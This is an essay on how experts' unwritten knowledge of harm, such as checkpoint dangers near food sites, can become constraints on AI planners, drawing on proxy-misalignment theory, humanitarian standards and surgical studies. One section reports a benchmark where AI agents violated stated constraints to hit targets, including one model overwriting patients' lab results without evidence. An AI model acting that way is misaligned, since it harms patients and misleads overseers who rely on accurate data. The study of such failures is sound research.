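# Turning experts' unwritten knowledge of how people get hurt into constraints on AI systems

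## Background: what an optimizer does with a harm nobody wrote down

People who work close to danger learn things about it that no metric records. A protection officer in an aid agency knows which road women avoid, and an experienced nurse sees that a patient is getting worse before the monitor shows it. When an organization hands part of its planning to an AI system, the system works from what someone has written down, so this knowledge tends to stay with the people who have it. AI safety, psychology, medicine, engineering and humanitarian practice all face the problem of transferring such knowledge.

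The AI system at issue is an *optimizer*, which searches for the action or plan that scores best on a stated *objective*. The objective is a quantity to raise or lower, such as the cost of reaching each household with food aid. A designer has two basic tools for steering an optimizer away from a harm, and both require that somebody has named the harm. A *side constraint* is a condition that a plan must meet, however much breaking it would improve the objective. A *reward term* (a *penalty*, if negative) adds to or subtracts from the objective, so the optimizer can trade the harm against gains elsewhere.

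Often nobody has written a harm down because much of what experts know is *tacit knowledge*, which they use but do not or cannot put into words. *Elicitation* is any planned way of getting knowledge out of a person, by interview, observation, records or tests. Humanitarian *protection*, action to keep people safe from violence, coercion, exploitation and abuse of their rights, depends heavily on both tacit knowledge and elicitation. *Professional Standards for Protection Work* (2024), which the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) drew up with other humanitarian and human rights organizations, defines protection more broadly and in more legal terms, as all activities aimed at full respect for a person's rights under human rights, humanitarian and refugee law. It defines a protection risk as actual or potential exposure to violence, coercion or deprivation. The risk grows with the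 threat and with people's vulnerability to it, and shrinks with their capacity to cope.

### An invented planner and a real road

Suppose an aid agency uses an AI planner to choose food distribution sites with the lowest cost per household reached. The planner has data on roads, warehouses, trucking prices and where people live. The cheapest site needs few truck journeys, but a protection officer knows that most families would have to walk there past a checkpoint where armed men have assaulted women. The planner's data doesn't include this danger, so it picks the site, which scores best on the only measure it has.

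Food distributions have exposed women to this kind of danger without any AI. Women from Nhialdiu, in northern South Sudan, walked 30 to 40 kilometres to collect food in the town of Bentiu, according to *Long walks for survival*, an article by the UN mission there (UNMISS). Aid organizations there recommend walking no more than five. *Conflict-Related Sexual Violence in Northern Unity* (2019), a joint report by UNMISS and the UN human rights office, documents attacks on 175 women and girls in the area between September and December 2018. Armed men raped 134 of them. All the victims were away from their home villages or some distance from the UN-protected camp at Bentiu when attacked. Local leaders said food shortages were the main reason for travelling, whether to buy food or to attend a distribution. Several places where attacks recurred were near barracks or checkpoints.

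Insecurity and a ruined road kept the trucks from reaching Nhialdiu; nobody at Bentiu had set out to minimize cost per household. But the case shows that when trucks stop short, the recipients walk the remaining distance, and the delivery budget does not account for that walk.

### Why omission does damage

The argument that omission is dangerous rests on three premises. The objective leaves out something people value. The omitted thing draws on the same resources as whatever the objective measures, so giving up some of it makes room for more of what is measured. And the search is strong enough to find and make such trades. In the invented example, the omitted thing is a safe walk, and the optimizer can shorten the trucks' trip by making the families' walk longer or worse.

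Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, turned this argument into a theorem. In their model, the state of the world, *s*, consists of *L* attributes, all of which a person values. The person's utility, *U*(*s*), is continuous and strictly increasing in every attribute. A second function, *C*(*s*), also continuous and strictly increasing in every attribute, represents the limit on shared resources. Only states with *C*(*s*) ≤ 0 are feasible, so at the limit one attribute can rise only if another falls. Each attribute also has a minimum value. The AI system receives a fixed proxy objective that increases with *J* of the attributes, where *J* < *L*, and does not depend on the others. It then changes the world step by step, pushing the proxy towards its highest attainable value.

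If this process settles at some state, every attribute that the proxy leaves out is at its floor. Suppose one of them were still above its floor. Lowering it slightly would free some of the shared resource, which the system could use to raise an attribute that the proxy counts. The proxy would then rise, so the original state could not have been the optimum. This happens even though the proxy doesn't penalize the omitted attributes and only gives them zero weight.

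A second theorem gives the conditions under which an attribute at its floor is a disaster. For every utility level *u*, the feasible states with utility of at least *u* must form a compact set. Loosely, pushing the world far enough in any direction must make it either impossible or bad, which tends to happen when returns diminish and costs rise. When this condition holds, optimizing any incomplete proxy eventually brings utility down to *u* or below, for any *u*, however low, provided that the floor of some unmentioned attribute is low enough. The condition is also necessary. If it fails, a system can maximize some incomplete proxy while utility keeps returning to an acceptable level. The theorem holds for every optimization algorithm and every choice of which attributes to mention.

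In a small example from the paper, a content recommender has four attributes that its designer values: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The proxy includes only revenue and engagement. As the system optimizes the proxy, total utility rises at first, so a designer who looked only at the early results would conclude that the system was working. Utility then levels off and falls. The best possible state has 5 units of each attribute, for a total utility of 20. The proxy's optimum has about 7.1 units each of revenue and engagement and none of the other two, for a total of about 14.

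How much harm an omission can do depends on how far the omitted attribute can fall before it reaches a natural limit. A feed with no diversity is dull, but a walk to collect food can become far more dangerous before its safety reaches any such limit. The theorem is therefore most worrying for the harms that protection officers deal with.

### When the result does not apply

The theorem describes the end of a long optimization, and many real planners stop far short of it. One that picks from a dozen candidate sites may happen to pick a safe one, and early gains on an incomplete objective are often real. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) shows how search strength matters when an objective scores only outcomes. In the paper's model, random or simple behaviour is safe because causing a catastrophe takes competence. A sufficiently capable agent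 with a fixed objective of this kind tends towards catastrophe unless the designer supplies an impractically large amount of information about what people want. Limiting the agent's capability by the right amount avoids the catastrophe and still produces something of value. The paper's catastrophes involve agents far more capable than a tool that ranks food distribution sites, so its result doesn't predict a catastrophe from such a tool. But even for such a tool, a stronger search makes the same gap in the objective more harmful.

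Omitting something from the objective also does little damage when the optimizer can't sacrifice it to score higher. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that if the system holds every unmentioned attribute at its starting level, a suitably chosen proxy matches true utility exactly, so every gain on the proxy is a real gain. An agency that delivered food to every door would come close to this, because families would have no walk for the planner to lengthen. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge, though, that holding a large set of unlisted attributes constant is generally hard.

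People can also revise the objective before the damage grows. In a version of the model with regular revisions, utility is sure to improve if three things are true: the proxy always contains the attributes that currently matter most for the resources they use, the system wastes nothing, and it changes the world no faster than people can react. Without the second assumption, the only way to guarantee against loss is to switch the system off at once. The model reasonably describes how an agency might deal with a harm that builds up slowly, such as lengthening queues. It fits assault badly, because a revision prompted by the first report from the checkpoint comes after somebody has been hurt.

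### The reply that capable models already know

One may object that this describes older software. A language model has learned from an enormous amount of text, including much about violence at checkpoints, so the agency could simply ask it. *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (Barnett, 2023) defends a general form of this view. It argues that GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, could tell good outcomes from bad ones almost as reliably as an average person, and could do so openly, in words. In Barnett's view, specifying what people value had turned out to be easier than researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an early AI safety organization, had expected.

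The reply seems right about dangers in general. *Safe distribution guidelines* (2017), a public document, advises mapping the routes to and from distribution sites and checking whether they are safe for women and children. A current model could very likely give the same advice if asked. But someone has to ask, or the system has to raise the matter unprompted and let it change the plan. According to Barnett, MIRI answered that the hard part had always been getting a system to care about human values, and Barnett did not claim that GPT-4 cared.

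*A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) provides later evidence of this gap between knowing and acting. It tested 12 models on 40 tasks in which a performance target conflicted with a legal, ethical or safety constraint. In one task, an agent recruiting for a clinical trial had to invite at least 50 eligible patients a day. The database held 30, plus 25 whose laboratory result lay just above the cut-off, and the agent could edit the files. Without evidence, one model declared the 25 results to be data entry errors and overwrote them. Across the 12 models, the share of runs with an intentional violation ranged from zero to 62.8%. When later asked to judge their own violations, seven of the eleven models that committed violations classed at least 82% of them as unethical, so ignorance is a poor explanation for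 most of these failures. The twelfth model, Claude Opus 4.7, committed no violations in 80 runs, so the gap is not inevitable, at least in synthetic tasks with other language models as judges.

Those agents had their constraints in writing. *Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) tests agents on requests that leave the important condition unsaid. For example, a request to delete old documents to free up space tacitly excludes files that have no backup. The best of 16 models met every unstated requirement in 48.3% of 205 scenarios. That result overstates the problem in ordinary use, because the researchers kept only scenarios that at least one leading model failed and at least one passed, and developers have since released stronger models. In many runs, the agent could have discovered the requirement with the tools it had, but it acted on its first view of the situation without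 checking. In *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026), a benchmark of software operations, the danger also comes from what harmless instructions leave open.

Writing the condition down helps, but it doesn't guarantee a safe plan. In the household tasks of *SENTINEL* (2025), explicit safety rules led nearly all the language models tested to produce safer plans, whether the rules were in plain English or in formal logic. The planners in *SPOC* (2026) often failed completely on hidden safety requirements, and they still struggled when the requirements were written in the prompt.

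Knowing about roads in general is also different from knowing this road. *Essential VAWG Risk Mitigation Actions* (2026), part of the IASC GBV Guidelines, advises aid agencies on reducing violence against women and girls. Its food security checklist includes the warning that "we cannot tell you exactly what will work in your specific context." The context around Bentiu changed within days. According to MSF's *125 women and girls seek emergency assistance* (2018), the medical organization Médecins Sans Frontières treated 104 survivors of sexual and gender-based violence in the first ten months of 2018, and then 125 in about a week at the end of November. No model trained before that month could have reflected the change. Women switched to other paths, and attackers found those too.

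A model that searches the news while it plans would do better, but only after someone had published an account, and the published accounts of Bentiu conflicted. A government mission called the allegations "unfounded and baseless". The UN investigators thought their own count was too low, partly because many survivors had gone home to villages without vehicle access or a telephone network.

The people who walk a road to reach aid are the most likely to know its dangers in time. Guidance from the World Food Programme (WFP) describes women, girls and other marginalized groups as experts on the risks of sexual exploitation and abuse they face in reaching aid, and says they know which people, places and processes feel unsafe. When Empowered Aid, a project on safer aid delivery, worked with Rohingya refugees, women and girls reported particular danger on the way back from a distribution, when they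 were carrying goods. A planner that measures only distance would score the two directions the same. Planners can act on such knowledge once they have it. After the Bentiu attacks, WFP worked with partners to reduce the danger, UNMISS began patrolling risky stretches of road on distribution days, and WFP prepared to bring distribution points closer to the communities. Each of these measures costs money, and an objective that counts only cost per household gives no reason to adopt them.

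Whether a warning like the protection officer's keeps anyone safe then depends on three things. The first is whether anyone can elicit the knowledge from the people who hold it, who may never have put it into words and may have good reasons to keep quiet. The second is whether what they tell includes the rare and serious harms, which even an experienced person may have met once or not at all. The third is whether the system, once given the warning, follows it even when a plan that violates it would score better on the system's objective.

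## What humanitarian protection standards say and what they leave to judgment

Humanitarian organizations have already written down part of what protection officers know. An engineer constraining the invented food planner would sensibly start with their standards, which look like ready-made side constraints. How well this works depends on the wording, since some rules give a distance in metres and others forbid "significant" harm without setting a threshold.

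### How the Professional Standards are built

The *Professional Standards for Protection Work* grew out of workshops that the ICRC led between 1996 and 2000. The first edition appeared in 2009, followed by revisions in 2013, 2018 and 2024. The advisory group for the fourth edition had 18 core members, according to an ICRC presentation. Its members came from organizations such as Amnesty International, Oxfam, the UN refugee agency (UNHCR) and the UN's humanitarian coordination office (OCHA), but served in a personal capacity. They also consulted local organizations, donors, academics and companies.

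The document has three layers. A *standard* uses "must" and sets a minimum obligation, and the ICRC advises organizations that cannot meet the standards to stay out of protection work. A *guideline* uses "should" and allows more flexibility, because not every organization can apply it all the time. *Explanatory notes* under each standard or guideline explain its reasons, limits and possible dilemmas. The notes are meant as illustration, and the ICRC warns against using them as an operating manual. Each organization has to decide how to build the standards into its own practice.

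These obligations apply to organizations that do protection work directly. The ICRC expects that a food agency that only needs to consider protection risks in its daily work will find more practical help elsewhere, for example in the Sphere standards described below. But Standard 2.5 affects such an agency indirectly, because it requires protection organizations to help others avoid causing harm. The protection officer in the invented example therefore has a professional duty to warn the food team about the checkpoint. The explanatory note gives two cases where such a warning matters: delivering relief to a camp where armed groups live among the displaced, and repairing water pumps in villages that their neighbours regularly raid.

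### From "cause no harm" to a ban on a technology

Standard 2.4 requires protection organizations to ensure that their work does not cause harm. Taken literally, this would rule out every distribution site, because someone might be hurt on the way to any of them. According to the explanatory note, however, harmful consequences are often extremely hard to foresee, and the obligation is to take measures to avoid them. A computer program would reject every plan if it enforced the standard's literal wording, and to enforce the note it would need a way to judge which measures were enough.

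Chapter 8, new in the 2024 edition, applies the same duty to digital technology in six standards and five guidelines. Standard 8.1 requires "all feasible measures" to minimize the risks that digital technologies create for affected people. Standard 8.3 requires organizations to avoid and mitigate harm from their own digital tools. The text beneath it prohibits them from using a technology if "significant harm, particularly to affected people's rights, cannot be prevented or mitigated".

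The chapter's strongest prohibition is therefore in the layer that the ICRC calls illustrative, although it is worded with "must". The ICRC's abridged edition of April 2025 keeps it there. A careful agency would treat it as binding anyway, because a duty to avoid harm would mean little if an organization that had failed to avoid it could carry on regardless.

The full edition also forbids organizations and their partners to experiment on affected people with untested tools. Before deploying a tool, an organization must have credible evidence that the tool is safe and effective, and must have consulted the people concerned. Such evidence would be hard to get for an AI planner. The agency could run the planner on past distributions, or have it propose sites that nobody acts on, but neither test would show how armed men respond when hundreds of families start using a new road. The abridged edition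 leaves out the ban on experiments and calls for proof of safety before a tool is used "at scale". Someone who read only that edition might conclude that a small pilot needs no such proof.

### Rules about metres, locks and daylight

*The Sphere Handbook* (2018), from the Sphere Association, is a voluntary code with minimum standards for water, food, shelter and health care in emergencies. A group of aid organizations and the Red Cross and Red Crescent Movement started the project in 1997. The handbook has four Protection Principles, which apply to all humanitarian work, including work by people with no protection training:

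1. Improve people's safety, dignity and rights, and do not expose them to further harm.
2. Make sure people can get aid according to need, without discrimination.
3. Help people recover from the effects of violence, coercion or deliberate deprivation, whether threatened or carried out.
4. Help people claim their rights.

The technical chapters are far more concrete. Food distribution points should be less than five kilometres from people's homes, the same limit that aid organizations recommended around Bentiu. Recipients should be able to travel both ways in daylight, and whoever chooses the site must consider armed checkpoints and military activity. A shared toilet should be at most 50 metres from the dwelling and serve no more than 20 people, though 50 is acceptable in the first phase of a sudden crisis. The indicators include the share of toilets with inside locks and adequate lighting,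 and the share that women and girls report as safe.

On sexual and domestic violence, the most detailed rules come from Ward and Lafrenière (2015), in *Guidelines for Integrating Gender-Based Violence Interventions in Humanitarian Action*. They wrote the guidelines for the Inter-Agency Standing Committee (IASC), which coordinates UN agencies and other aid organizations. The IASC's website still described them in 2026 as the key inter-agency resource on reducing such risks. The volume on food security tells staff to:

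- begin and end distributions early enough for women and girls to get home safely in daylight;
- appoint women as guardians, with vests and whistles, to oversee unloading, registration and distribution;
- keep packages light enough for women, children and people with disabilities to manage;
- choose sites whose access roads are clearly marked and in frequent use by other people;
- make the assistance large enough that nobody has to exchange sex for food.

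The last rule shows that a food planner can cause harm without choosing a dangerous site. It could lower its cost per household by giving each household less food, which would increase the pressure on women to trade sex for food.

Ward and Lafrenière also tell aid workers to assume that gender-based violence is occurring, whether or not there is evidence of it. Survivors often do not report it, and collecting figures in an emergency can endanger them. The instruction matters for software because a route planner that treats an empty incident table as zero risk will favour roads where nobody has dared to report violence.

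Even the concrete rules can have unintended effects. The IASC (2015) volume on water and sanitation links long walks to latrines, and latrines without lights or locks, to a higher risk of sexual assault. An Oxfam literature review cites a survey in Haiti in which teenage girls said they were afraid to use latrines at night because there was no lighting. These findings suggest a rule that every latrine should be lit, but the Sphere Association warns that lights can attract people who want to use them for other purposes. It advises staff to work with those most at risk to find additional ways of reducing the danger. Separate distribution sites for women have a similar drawback, because an attacker may more easily pick out a woman leaving alone.

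Food aid can arrive as planned and still create danger. After Typhoon Haiyan struck the Philippines in 2013, the military dropped food from the air to islands and mountain areas that nobody could reach otherwise. Ward and Lafrenière write that when no one is there to coordinate, the physically strongest people tend to get most of the food and can then extort favours, including sex, from those who have none. The aid organizations responsible for coordinating food assistance argued that aircraft should drop food only where a team was already on the ground. Ward and Lafrenière explain the danger but don't count actual cases of exploitation.

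### What a program could check

The table below takes four of these rules and asks what it would take to apply them to the invented planner.

| Rule | What a program can check | What someone must find out locally | What needs judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| The site is less than 5 km from homes | Distance along mapped roads | Where people are living this week and which paths they use | Whether a safer road of 6 km is better |
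| People can travel both ways in daylight | Opening hours, sunset and estimated walking time | Queue lengths and walking speed with a load | Whose pace to plan for |
| Other people use the road frequently | Traffic counts, if anyone collects them | Who uses the road, and when | Whether their presence makes it safer |
| The site takes account of armed checkpoints | Distance to known checkpoints | Who is at the checkpoint and how they treat women | Whether an escort or patrol would make the route acceptable |

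In each row, the part left to the program depends on local facts that go out of date. The first row also shows that following a number can make people less safe.

The ban under Standard 8.3 is harder to turn into software because almost every important term in it requires judgment. The exception is "digital technology", which plainly covers the planner.

The ICRC uses "harm" broadly, to include effects on life, safety, physical and psychological well-being, dignity, livelihood and fundamental rights. A program can count deaths and injuries if someone records them, but it is unlikely to have a record of people being humiliated in a queue unless staff ask about it.

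"Significant" has no numerical threshold. An assault is clearly significant to the person assaulted, but it is less clear what to do about a site that raises the estimated chance of assault from one in 20,000 journeys to one in 10,000, particularly if the alternative is to deliver no food. The phrase about people's rights indicates which harms deserve most weight, but not how much harm is too much.

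Whether an agency "cannot" prevent a harm depends on money and effort. A patrol, a second site or a truck that brings food closer might remove the danger, but each costs money. An agency with no budget for a patrol might say that it cannot prevent the harm, or that it has chosen not to pay for one. "Feasible" in Standard 8.1 raises the same problem. If an optimizer is told to take all feasible measures, someone has to decide whether a measure that doubles the cost per household is feasible.

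The phrase "prevented or mitigated" leaves the most to judgment. Read literally, the ban applies only when an organization can neither prevent nor mitigate a harm, and an organization can nearly always mitigate a harm a little. A sign warning women about the checkpoint would then be enough to permit the site. The more sensible reading is that the organization must keep mitigating until the remaining harm is no longer significant, but "significant" is undefined.

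Software can still enforce a procedure around these words. It can block a plan until a named person has recorded a recent risk assessment, listed who was consulted and stated whether significant harm remains. It can also reject the plan if that person states that significant harm remains. These checks make it harder to skip the judgment by accident, but a careless judgment can still pass them.

### Why the authors left the words open

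The document leaves "significant" undefined partly because it serves very different organizations. Some visit prisoners in confidence, and others publish accusations against governments. The ICRC regards this diversity as a strength, so it sets a shared minimum and says it does not want everyone to work the same way. Organizations with more expertise can adopt stricter internal standards, which then take precedence. This approach leaves the definition to each agency, so neither point shows that an agency should leave the term undefined for its own planner.

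According to the Sphere Association, the right number changes with circumstances, even within one agency. Its handbook distinguishes universal standards from the indicators used to check whether a response meets them. The usual minimum is 15 litres of water per person per day. In the acute phase of a drought, 7.5 litres may be appropriate for a short time, while in a middle-income city 50 may be the minimum needed to preserve health and dignity. A software planner with 15 litres written into its code would set the minimum too high for the drought and far too low for the city.

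Numerical limits have another weakness when an optimizer applies them. If a planner must keep every site within five kilometres and otherwise minimize cost, it will choose a 4.9-kilometre walk over a four-kilometre one whenever that saves money. The limit was meant as a sign that access was reasonably safe, but the optimizer only has to satisfy the limit. The rule therefore has the same gap that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found in incomplete objectives.

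A single error rate can also combine errors that differ morally. The Sphere Association suggests keeping errors in selecting food recipients below 10 per cent. It distinguishes between giving food to people who don't qualify, which may be wasteful or disruptive, and missing people who do, which can kill them. In a sudden crisis, it considers the first kind of error more acceptable. A program that minimized the combined error rate would treat both kinds as equal.

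These are good arguments against relying on numbers alone, but they don't justify leaving everything open. The organization that benefits from cheaper delivery is often the one deciding whether a harm is significant, and a vague rule lets it decide in its own favour without anyone noticing. A firm limit at least makes a breach visible. The handbook's way of handling exceptions is a workable compromise. An organization that cannot meet a minimum should agree on any change with others, report the shortfall widely, assess the effect on the population and act to reduce the harm. For the planner, this would mean setting fixed limits for whatever can be measured and allowing a person to depart from them if they give a public reason each time. The limits would still need local review, because a plan can satisfy all of them and still lead past the checkpoint.

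### When a data system does its job and exposes people

The registration of Rohingya refugees in Bangladesh, which involved a database rather than an AI planner, shows what can happen when this kind of judgment goes wrong. From 2018, UNHCR and the Bangladeshi government registered hundreds of thousands of people who had fled violence in Myanmar and gave them identity cards that they needed for aid. The system worked as a way of organizing assistance, but Bangladesh also gave Myanmar details of at least 830,000 refugees so that it could assess them for possible return.

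Human Rights Watch interviewed 24 of the refugees and published its findings in June 2021 in *UN Shared Rohingya Data Without Informed Consent*. It concluded that UNHCR had not carried out the full data impact assessment its own policy required, and that in some cases it had failed to obtain informed consent. UNHCR denied wrongdoing. It said that staff had explained the purposes of the exercise and asked permission to share the data, and that refugees who refused could still receive services. Twenty-four interviews cannot establish how often consent failed among so many people, but they do show that a ticked consent box is weak evidence of a free choice when the person ticking it believes that food depends on the answer.

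In April 2025, Bangladesh's government announced that Myanmar had confirmed 180,000 people on the lists as eligible to return, so the data was still in use years after it was collected. Staff from UNHCR and Human Rights Watch had contributed to the new digital chapter of the Professional Standards. In Standard 8.4, the ICRC now states that aid should not be strictly conditional on giving personal data or using a particular digital tool, and that people should always have an alternative. It also tells organizations to respect local objections to a technology and to consider not deploying it.

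The ICRC's 2025 text accepts that AI can help protection work. It requires organizations to ensure that data are correct and that bias in a dataset or algorithm does not cause negative consequences. Digital tools should add to face-to-face contact, not replace it. The ICRC's full edition also asks for the highest possible degree of human oversight and control over how these systems function and what they produce. For the invented planner, that would mean having a person who can reject the cheapest site and who hears from the families who would have to walk there.

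The full edition also lists lower costs among the reasons organizations adopt digital technology. According to a footnote, however, there is little data or analysis on how much money digitalization saves in humanitarian work. An agency weighing an AI planner against the risk on the road may therefore be uncertain about the savings as well as the harm.

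## Tacit knowledge and why experts leave things out

Humanitarian standards rely on experienced staff to judge what counts as "significant" or "feasible". An engineer working on the invented food planner might therefore ask the protection officer to write that judgment down as a list of rules. The officer could work on the list for a week and still leave out dangers she would spot at once on the road. Philosophers and sociologists have tried to explain why such knowledge is hard to state. Psychologists and surgical educators have studied how much experts leave out and how reliable their stated reasons are.

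### Knowing how and knowing that

The philosopher Gilbert Ryle, in *Knowing How and Knowing That* (1945), distinguished knowing that something is true from knowing how to do something. He argued that acting intelligently does not consist of first considering the right propositions and then putting them into practice, because considering a proposition is itself something a person can do well or badly. If doing it well required first considering another proposition, the same would apply to that one, and nobody would ever act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Gilbert Ryle* gives the examples of recipes and maps, which people can follow badly and need practice to follow well.

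Rules for the planner have the same limit. "Avoid dangerous checkpoints" helps only someone who can tell which checkpoints are dangerous. The officer can add that a checkpoint is dangerous if the men there drink on duty, but then somebody has to recognize that they are drinking. More rules may help, but at some point a person or a system has to recognize the situation without a rule.

Some philosophers reject Ryle's conclusion. According to *Knowing how to* (Navarro, 2021), Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson started the current debate in 2001 by defending the opposing view, that knowing how is a form of knowing facts. The encyclopedia's entry *Knowledge How* adds that scholars disagree about what Ryle's argument was. One version assumes that a person must contemplate a proposition to use it, which an opponent can deny. The engineer doesn't need to settle the dispute, because even if the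 officer's skill consists entirely of knowing facts, she may be unable to state them.

Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, popularized the term "tacit knowledge" and summed it up as "we can know more than we can tell". For example, we can pick out a familiar face among a million without being able to explain how. *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms*, a philosophical critique of later work on the subject, points out that Polanyi's phrase is ambiguous. It could mean that we cannot tell everything we know at one time, or that we can never tell some of it. If the second reading is right, an agency has less reason to pay for long interviews with its protection staff.

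### Three kinds of tacit knowledge

In the 1970s the sociologist Harry Collins visited six of the seven British laboratories that were trying to build a new type of laser, which American laboratories already had working. Written instructions were available, but everyone who built a working laser had also talked to someone who had one. One important detail was that a lead at the top of the device had to be short, because of its electrical inductance. Some builders got this right by copying an existing laser, without knowing that the length mattered.

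*Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* objects that it is odd to call this knowledge if nobody knew about the lead. The objection matters in practice. Suppose an agency's trucks have always unloaded on the near side of a river, which happens to keep people away from an armed group. If no one on the staff knows why the habit is safe, interviews will not reveal the reason, though someone who studied where the trucks stop might notice the pattern.

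In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010), Collins divided tacit knowledge into relational, somatic and collective types. He defended the division in *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, a reply to two reviewers.

*Relational* tacit knowledge is knowledge that people could put into words, at least a piece at a time, but haven't. They may be keeping a secret, or may not realize what the listener needs to know, which Collins calls "mismatched saliences". The invented protection officer might know that soldiers at the checkpoint start demanding food when their pay is late, but not have told the food team because they only asked whether the road was passable.

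*Somatic* tacit knowledge depends on what human bodies and brains can do. Polanyi's formula for staying upright on a bicycle relates the radius of each turn to the rider's speed and angle of imbalance. No human rides by calculating it, but Collins suggests that a robot with faster reactions might. He therefore holds that somatic knowledge can in principle be made explicit, even though the skilled person may be unable to describe it or use the description. A driver who brakes before a checkpoint because the men there are standing differently has roughly this kind of skill. Researchers with enough film might work out which changes in posture the driver reacts to.

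*Collective* tacit knowledge belongs to a society, and individuals draw on it by living there. Collins thinks nobody can make it explicit "as far as we can foresee", meaning that small steps from present knowledge won't be enough to do so. In his example, machines can do much of a master baker's work, but judging how much a loaf may vary takes a sense of what other people will accept. Protection workers need the same kind of sense to tell whether a soldier's joke is a threat, or whether the order of a queue humiliates the widows at the back. A planner that respected the ICRC's broad definition of harm would need access to such judgments.

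Collins does not rule out that a breakthrough will one day explain the social world. His claim also concerns what people can make explicit, not what a machine can learn to predict from examples. A trained model can pick up some shared judgment that written criteria miss.

According to Collins, the three kinds of tacit knowledge usually occur together and feel the same to someone who lacks them, and that person can acquire them only through contact with people who have them. An interviewer therefore can't sort the officer's knowledge into kinds beforehand and has to ask her questions to find out how much of it she can put into words.

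### Four reasons a danger goes unmentioned

Collins classes both secrets and mismatched saliences, the things an expert doesn't think to mention, as relational tacit knowledge. Anyone trying to keep people safe has to separate the two, because further questions will help an officer who didn't think of something but could endanger someone if she is keeping quiet on purpose. Experts also leave out what has become automatic and what nobody can express. Each of these four reasons for silence calls for a different response.

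The easiest problem to fix is a danger the officer never thought to mention. She may assume that everyone knows the walk home is the more dangerous one. The engineer can show her the planner's proposed site on a map and ask what could go wrong there. With a concrete plan in front of her, she will think of things that a general question would not bring to mind. A colleague from outside the agency can also ask about what insiders take for granted.

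Other knowledge has become automatic. After a few hundred site visits, the officer may check for hiding places along a path without noticing that she does it. If someone asks what she looks for, she will probably repeat her training manual. Watching her on a visit works better, as does using prompts to take her slowly through a real incident. Interviewers use such prompts in cognitive task analysis (CTA), a family of methods for recovering the cues and judgments behind expert performance.

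Some of what she knows may be impossible to put into words. In that case, further interviews can do harm by producing rules that only look complete. The agency can instead ask her to judge many possible sites without giving reasons, or keep her in charge of the final decision.

The fourth reason is that speaking would be unsafe. The officer may know about an assault only because one of two women on the road that day told her, so repeating the story would expose them both. She may also fear that the agency will lose its permission to work in the area if she names a commander. Writing such things down adds to the danger because records can be passed on, as the Rohingya registration data was.

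The agency needs to respond to this silence by reducing how much the officer has to disclose, but a manager who mistakes it for forgetfulness will press her harder. She could, for example, mark a site as unacceptable and give the reason only to one trusted colleague, who keeps it out of the planner's records. Even then, soldiers who see deliveries move the day after an assault may guess that somebody talked, so the agency might change several sites at once. The drawback of this secrecy is that nobody else can check the officer's reason or notice that it also applies to the next road.

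### What surgeons left out

Protection work has no standard list of steps that could be used to check what an expert's account leaves out. Surgery comes closer to having one, and researchers have compared surgeons' descriptions of an operation with lists of what it involves.

Sullivan, Ortega and colleagues (2008), in *Assessing the teaching of procedural skills*, filmed three colorectal surgeons teaching junior doctors to do a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a flexible camera. All three were known in their department as outstanding teachers, and the researchers told them to think aloud and be as thorough as possible. A researcher then went through the recordings with the surgeons and asked about their decisions. From these interviews the team listed 26 essential steps and 14 or 16 decisions (the paper gives both numbers). The table shows how much of each list the surgeons had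 covered while teaching.

| Surgeon | Steps for which the surgeon said what to do | Steps for which the surgeon explained how | Decisions mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 61% | 50% | 43% |
| B | 46% | 30% | 25% |
| C | 50% | 26% | 38% |

One of the listed decisions is how much the surgeon can push without causing harm, which is the kind of information a side constraint needs. If an officer lists her actions (visit the site, walk the road, talk to the women's committee) but not the point at which she would reject the site, the engineer has little to write into a planner.

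Sullivan and colleagues acknowledge that other experts might have produced different results, since the lists came from the same three surgeons. Only one analyst did the work, so nobody tested whether a second would have agreed. Some omissions may also have been harmless, because the junior doctors watching could see part of what the surgeon did.

*The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014) reports a similar study with a longer list of contributors. Three experts at the University of Southern California taught a cricothyrotomy, an emergency operation that opens an airway through the front of the neck. They then gave CTA interviews, and the researchers recruited three more surgeons to help produce a "gold standard" list of 46 steps. While teaching, the experts had omitted on average:

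- 71% of the clinical knowledge steps (10 of 14);
- 51% of the action steps (14 of 27);
- 73% of the decision steps (3.6 of 5).

The experts explained how to carry out only 13% of the action steps. In the interviews, they first described the procedure without help, covering 44% of the full list of steps. Prompting raised this to 66%, so a single expert still left out about a third of the steps.

The meaning of these percentages depends on how the list of steps was made. *The Effectiveness of a Cognitive Task Analysis Informed Curriculum to Increase Self-Efficacy* (Campbell, Tirapelle and colleagues, 2011) describes how a team at the same university made such a list for the same operation. The team interviewed six trauma surgeons separately, had each check the resulting document, and combined the six versions. A surgeon who doesn't mention a step on a combined list may have forgotten it or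 may work differently, so percentages based on such a list would include disagreement as well as omission. They could also be too low, because a step that all six surgeons forgot would never reach the list. If the prompted interviews supplied part of the list, those interviews were likely to score well against it.

The usual explanation for the omissions is that long practice makes knowledge automatic. This may be right for colonoscopy, but Campbell and colleagues note that even expert surgeons rarely perform a cricothyrotomy. Some of the steps the surgeons left out may be ones they had half forgotten or thought too obvious to mention, and a different kind of question might recover those.

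A third study, *The Use of Cognitive Task Analysis to Improve Instructional Descriptions of Procedures* (Clark, Pugh and colleagues, 2012), compared three ways of asking trauma surgeons how to insert a temporary shunt into the main artery of the thigh. Four surgeons described the procedure from memory, five described it with surgical instruments and visual aids in front of them, and one had a CTA interview. The surgeons who worked from memory omitted nearly 70% of the necessary decision steps, and the CTA interview produced by far the most complete description. But because only one surgeon had the CTA interview, the study can't separate the effect of the method from that surgeon's ability to explain things, even though the surgeon was chosen at random.

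Studies like these have led to a general rule. *Using cognitive task analysis to capture expert knowledge and skills*, a course description by Yates, Feldon and Clark, says that experts omit about 70% of their decisions when they describe a complex task. The surgical evidence is too thin to support that number, because each study covers only three or four surgeons and the research groups overlap. It does support the weaker claim that good teachers can leave out much of what they know even when they are trying to be thorough, and that they leave out decisions at least as readily as actions.

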